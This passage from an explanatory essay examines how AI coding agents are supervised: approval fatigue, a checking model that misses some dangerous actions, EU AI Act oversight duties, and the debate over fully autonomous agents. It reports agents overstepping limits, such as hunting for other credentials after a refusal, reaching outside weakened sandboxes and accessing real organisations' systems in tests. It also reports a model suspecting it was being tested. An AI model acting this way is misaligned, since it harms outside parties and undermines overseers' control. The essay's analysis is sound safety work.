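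The agent also stops by itself to request clarification, over twice as often on highly complex tasks as on very simple ones. On complex tasks, it does this more often than users interrupt it. It stops to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to seek approval or confirmation in 11%. The user acts as a consultant when choosing between approaches and as an approver when providing a password or an approval, so one session can move between levels without anybody changing a setting.

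Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The developer who asks the agent to fix the voucher charge and lets it choose the files is typical.

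Agents took about five actions per prompt in sessions that showed the user to be a novice at the task, compared with 12 for an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert on a script that reconciles accounts. Agents likely do more per prompt for experts because experts give more precise instructions.

Anthropic sells the product it measured, and a model classified the decisions, the expertise and the reasons for stopping. Nearly all the sessions concern software, where tests make mistakes relatively easy to find. The figures may not apply to an agent that drafts contracts, because a lawyer could take as long to find its mistakes as to draft the contract.

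### Why fewer approvals need not mean less supervision

Approving commands is only one way to supervise an agent. Suppose the voucher repair takes 40 commands and one of them is a mistake. One developer approves all 40 at three seconds each, which takes two minutes but gives the mistake only three seconds of attention. Another approves no individual commands but watches the test results and spends five minutes reading the finished change. The second developer has probably supervised the work better.

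Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works only if its mistakes can still be corrected. If a command deletes customers' orders from a database without a backup, a person's brief check before approving it is the only chance to prevent the loss. It therefore makes sense to reserve individual approvals for actions that nobody can undo.

Human approval also becomes a weaker check as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's requests, and that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The 93% figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of those requests may have been harmless. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to plant some harmful requests and count how many of them users accepted.

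Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Of the interruptions it analysed, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction. Most importantly, both trends describe users grouped by experience, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who switched on automatic approval. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the interruption rate for automatically approved sessions.

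Even then, supervision by watching is limited because people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, as the research on control rooms and test cars found.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Some of the apparently irreversible actions may have been simulations, which Anthropic could not always distinguish from real work.

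### When software gives the approval

Claude Code's "auto mode" is an alternative to constant approval requests. It lets the agent read files and edit the project's own code freely. For riskier actions, such as most commands or anything outside the project, a separate model checks whether the user has authorised them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to a person.

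Anthropic tested the checking model on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

For illustration, if ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. These false alarms do little harm because a blocked agent usually tries another way, but a person who received all 48 alarms might start to ignore them.

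Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review each action carefully. This assessment is fair. It also shows why "requires approval" is ambiguous, since the approver can be a person or a machine. In auto mode, as with the laser scanner in SAPIENT, both the requester and the approver are machines. Unless the user is watching, no person reviews the actions that the checking model allows.

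### What agents do with their limits

A permission setting describes what an agent may do, but the agent's conduct can differ. Sometimes the agent interprets a vague instruction too broadly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, an agent that had been refused access looked for other credentials instead of asking. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they were trying to finish the user's task and had no hostile aim.

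Developers often enforce limits with a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic tests how its models behave when a sandbox is faulty by giving them tasks in deliberately weakened ones. In these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The Mythos 5.2 result matters beyond the few organisations with access to Mythos because the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, as stated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

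These percentages are more useful for comparing models, and the fall from 39% to about 3% is large. They don't measure rates in ordinary work, where most sandboxes are presumably sounder and offer less temptation. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2's output more often included suspicions that it was being tested, so its behaviour in real use may be worse than its score suggests.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, a higher figure for a broader kind of conduct. These models misbehaved afterwards far less often than earlier ones. Simple measures at deployment reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of 30% to 1.2%. One measure was to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model, which suggests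 that some models cross a boundary partly because nobody has made it clear.

Agents have also affected outsiders during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models.

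In other cases, the people who set an agent's limits were wrong about what those limits were. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring, but four in 481 million can't be used as a failure rate, because many of those transcripts came from settings where an agent could not have reached the internet.

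Such conduct should affect an agent's grade. Suppose the bookshop's agent may work only on a test copy of the website. It finds a password for the live customer database, uses it to check some real orders, and completes the repair without help. No human intervened, so the agent gets the best possible score for human intervention. But the four-grade scheme defines autonomy as completing a task within a defined scope, and the agent left that scope, so it should fail the grade for this task, however good the repair is. A buyer who looks only at how rarely an agent needs help could prefer one that breaks its limits to avoid asking.

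### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act does not rank those levels. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system needs only some independence from human involvement to fit the quoted phrase. The guidelines exclude systems that work solely under full manual control, but include systems that need a person to provide the input and then generate the output by themselves.

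All four arrangements at the bookshop therefore involve an AI system, including the one where the model only gives advice. The requirement to infer narrows the definition more, because it excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, like the one that locked the warehouse storeroom. The US law on border towers sets a stricter standard for autonomy, which a tower must meet to qualify for funding.

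Whether the Act imposes stricter duties on a system depends mainly on what the system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, whereas one that repairs a bookshop's checkout normally would not. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. These measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context.

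The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so supervision on the loop can be enough. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A high-risk agent that gave its user only an off switch, as at Level 5, would probably not comply, because the user could not correct a single bad decision without stopping the whole agent.

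The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply to most systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. An employer could therefore use a recruitment agent in the EU in December 2026, before the Act's oversight duties applied to it, although data protection law already restricts some fully automated decisions about people.

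### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risks to people increase as people cede more control to an agent. They worry most about safety, because harm to life also destroys whatever else people value. They therefore favour agents that leave people some control.

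One reason to agree is that small errors can build up when nobody intervenes, as Feng and colleagues also warn. If each of 100 steps had a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Agents do better when they can check their own work, as the bookshop's agent did with its tests, but tests catch only the kinds of error somebody thought to test for.

The argument for delegation within limits is that constant approval gives people less control than intended. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor and intervene. The company benefits commercially if regulators accept this, but the evidence of approval fatigue supports it. Security teams already set limits in advance for responses that cannot wait for a person. Feng and colleagues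 add that human involvement can make the result worse if the material is too complex for the user to follow. They think careful development of a Level 5 agent may be justified if it works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world.

The two sides partly mean different things by "fully autonomous". The highest level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale is an agent that creates and runs new code by itself. Read literally, this includes a coding agent confined to a test copy of a website, where the worst likely result is a bad repair that the developer throws away. *Defining AI Agents* holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Under the four-grade scheme, such agents are plainly already in operation for tasks as narrow as the voucher repair.

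The disagreement is about whether the limits hold. Mitchell and colleagues' case is strongest for agents with broad access. The incidents of 2026 strengthened it, because some limits existed only in the testers' instructions. Banning every agent that finishes a job alone would still go too far, since a closed environment can work if people check that it is closed. The bookshop could let its agent work all night on a copy of the website with invented orders and no live passwords, but require a developer's approval before the repair goes live or any customer gets a refund.
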